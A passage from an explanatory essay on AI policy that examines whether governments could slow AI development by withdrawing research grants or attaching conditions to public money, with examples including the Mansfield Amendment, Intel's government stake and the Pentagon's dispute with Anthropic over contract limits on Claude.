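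However, some public grants do advance capability, as the history of neural networks shows. Protecting every AI grant for the sake of safety research would therefore also protect research that makes models more powerful. The two kinds of research can be hard to separate. Researchers interested in safety helped develop methods for training models on human preferences, and those methods later made chatbots much more useful and easier to sell.

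A government that wanted to slow AI could try to end its capability grants and keep funding evaluation and safety research. Someone would have to sort the projects, and experience with the Mansfield Amendment suggests that many scientists would describe their work as safety research if this kept their grants. Officials would often be unable to tell whether they were right. Even perfect sorting would remove only a small part of the money behind frontier models, though it would avoid making oversight worse.

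### Conditions on public money

A government that withdraws funding usually gives up its influence over the work. It can instead keep paying but attach conditions, such as safety tests or limits on how people use a product. A recipient that refuses the conditions loses the money.

This works better the more the recipient needs the money. Universities that depend on federal grants can hardly refuse the new conditions on virus research. Intel, the American chipmaker, was also in a weak position in August 2025, after heavy losses. It gave the US government a stake of about 10% in return for $8.9 billion in awards it had already won but not yet received.

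Anthropic needed its government customers much less. At its third-quarter rate it was earning about $67 billion a year, so a condition that cost it even 1% of its sales would cost about $670 million, nearly seven times the yearly value of the Pentagon agreement. Refusing such a condition would be cheaper unless the government could threaten a larger loss. Hegseth did so by ordering contractors to avoid the company and warning that he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without its restrictions. Neither threat depended on Anthropic's need for federal money, and the company still did not give way.

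The Pentagon was using its contract conditions to remove limits on AI. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered the department to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services, which leaves suppliers less able to restrict how the military uses their models. Pyati reports that the department also started a strategy that month to make the armed forces "AI-first". A later administration could use the same kind of clause to demand stricter testing, though a developer with enough private customers could again refuse.

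No major government now appears to be withdrawing funding, or attaching conditions to it, to slow AI at home. The American and Chinese governments are both promoting the technology, and Britain announced in 2025 that it would increase its public AI computing capacity twentyfold by 2030. The closest example is an American condition meant to slow a rival country, which requires companies that accept chip subsidies to agree not to expand advanced chip production in China for ten years.

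Anthropic has itself called for a slower pace, but thezvi reads its prospectus as saying that it will not slow down alone and wants any slowdown to cover the whole industry. Conditions on government contracts could not easily achieve that, because a developer that accepted them might lose customers to a rival that took no government contracts.
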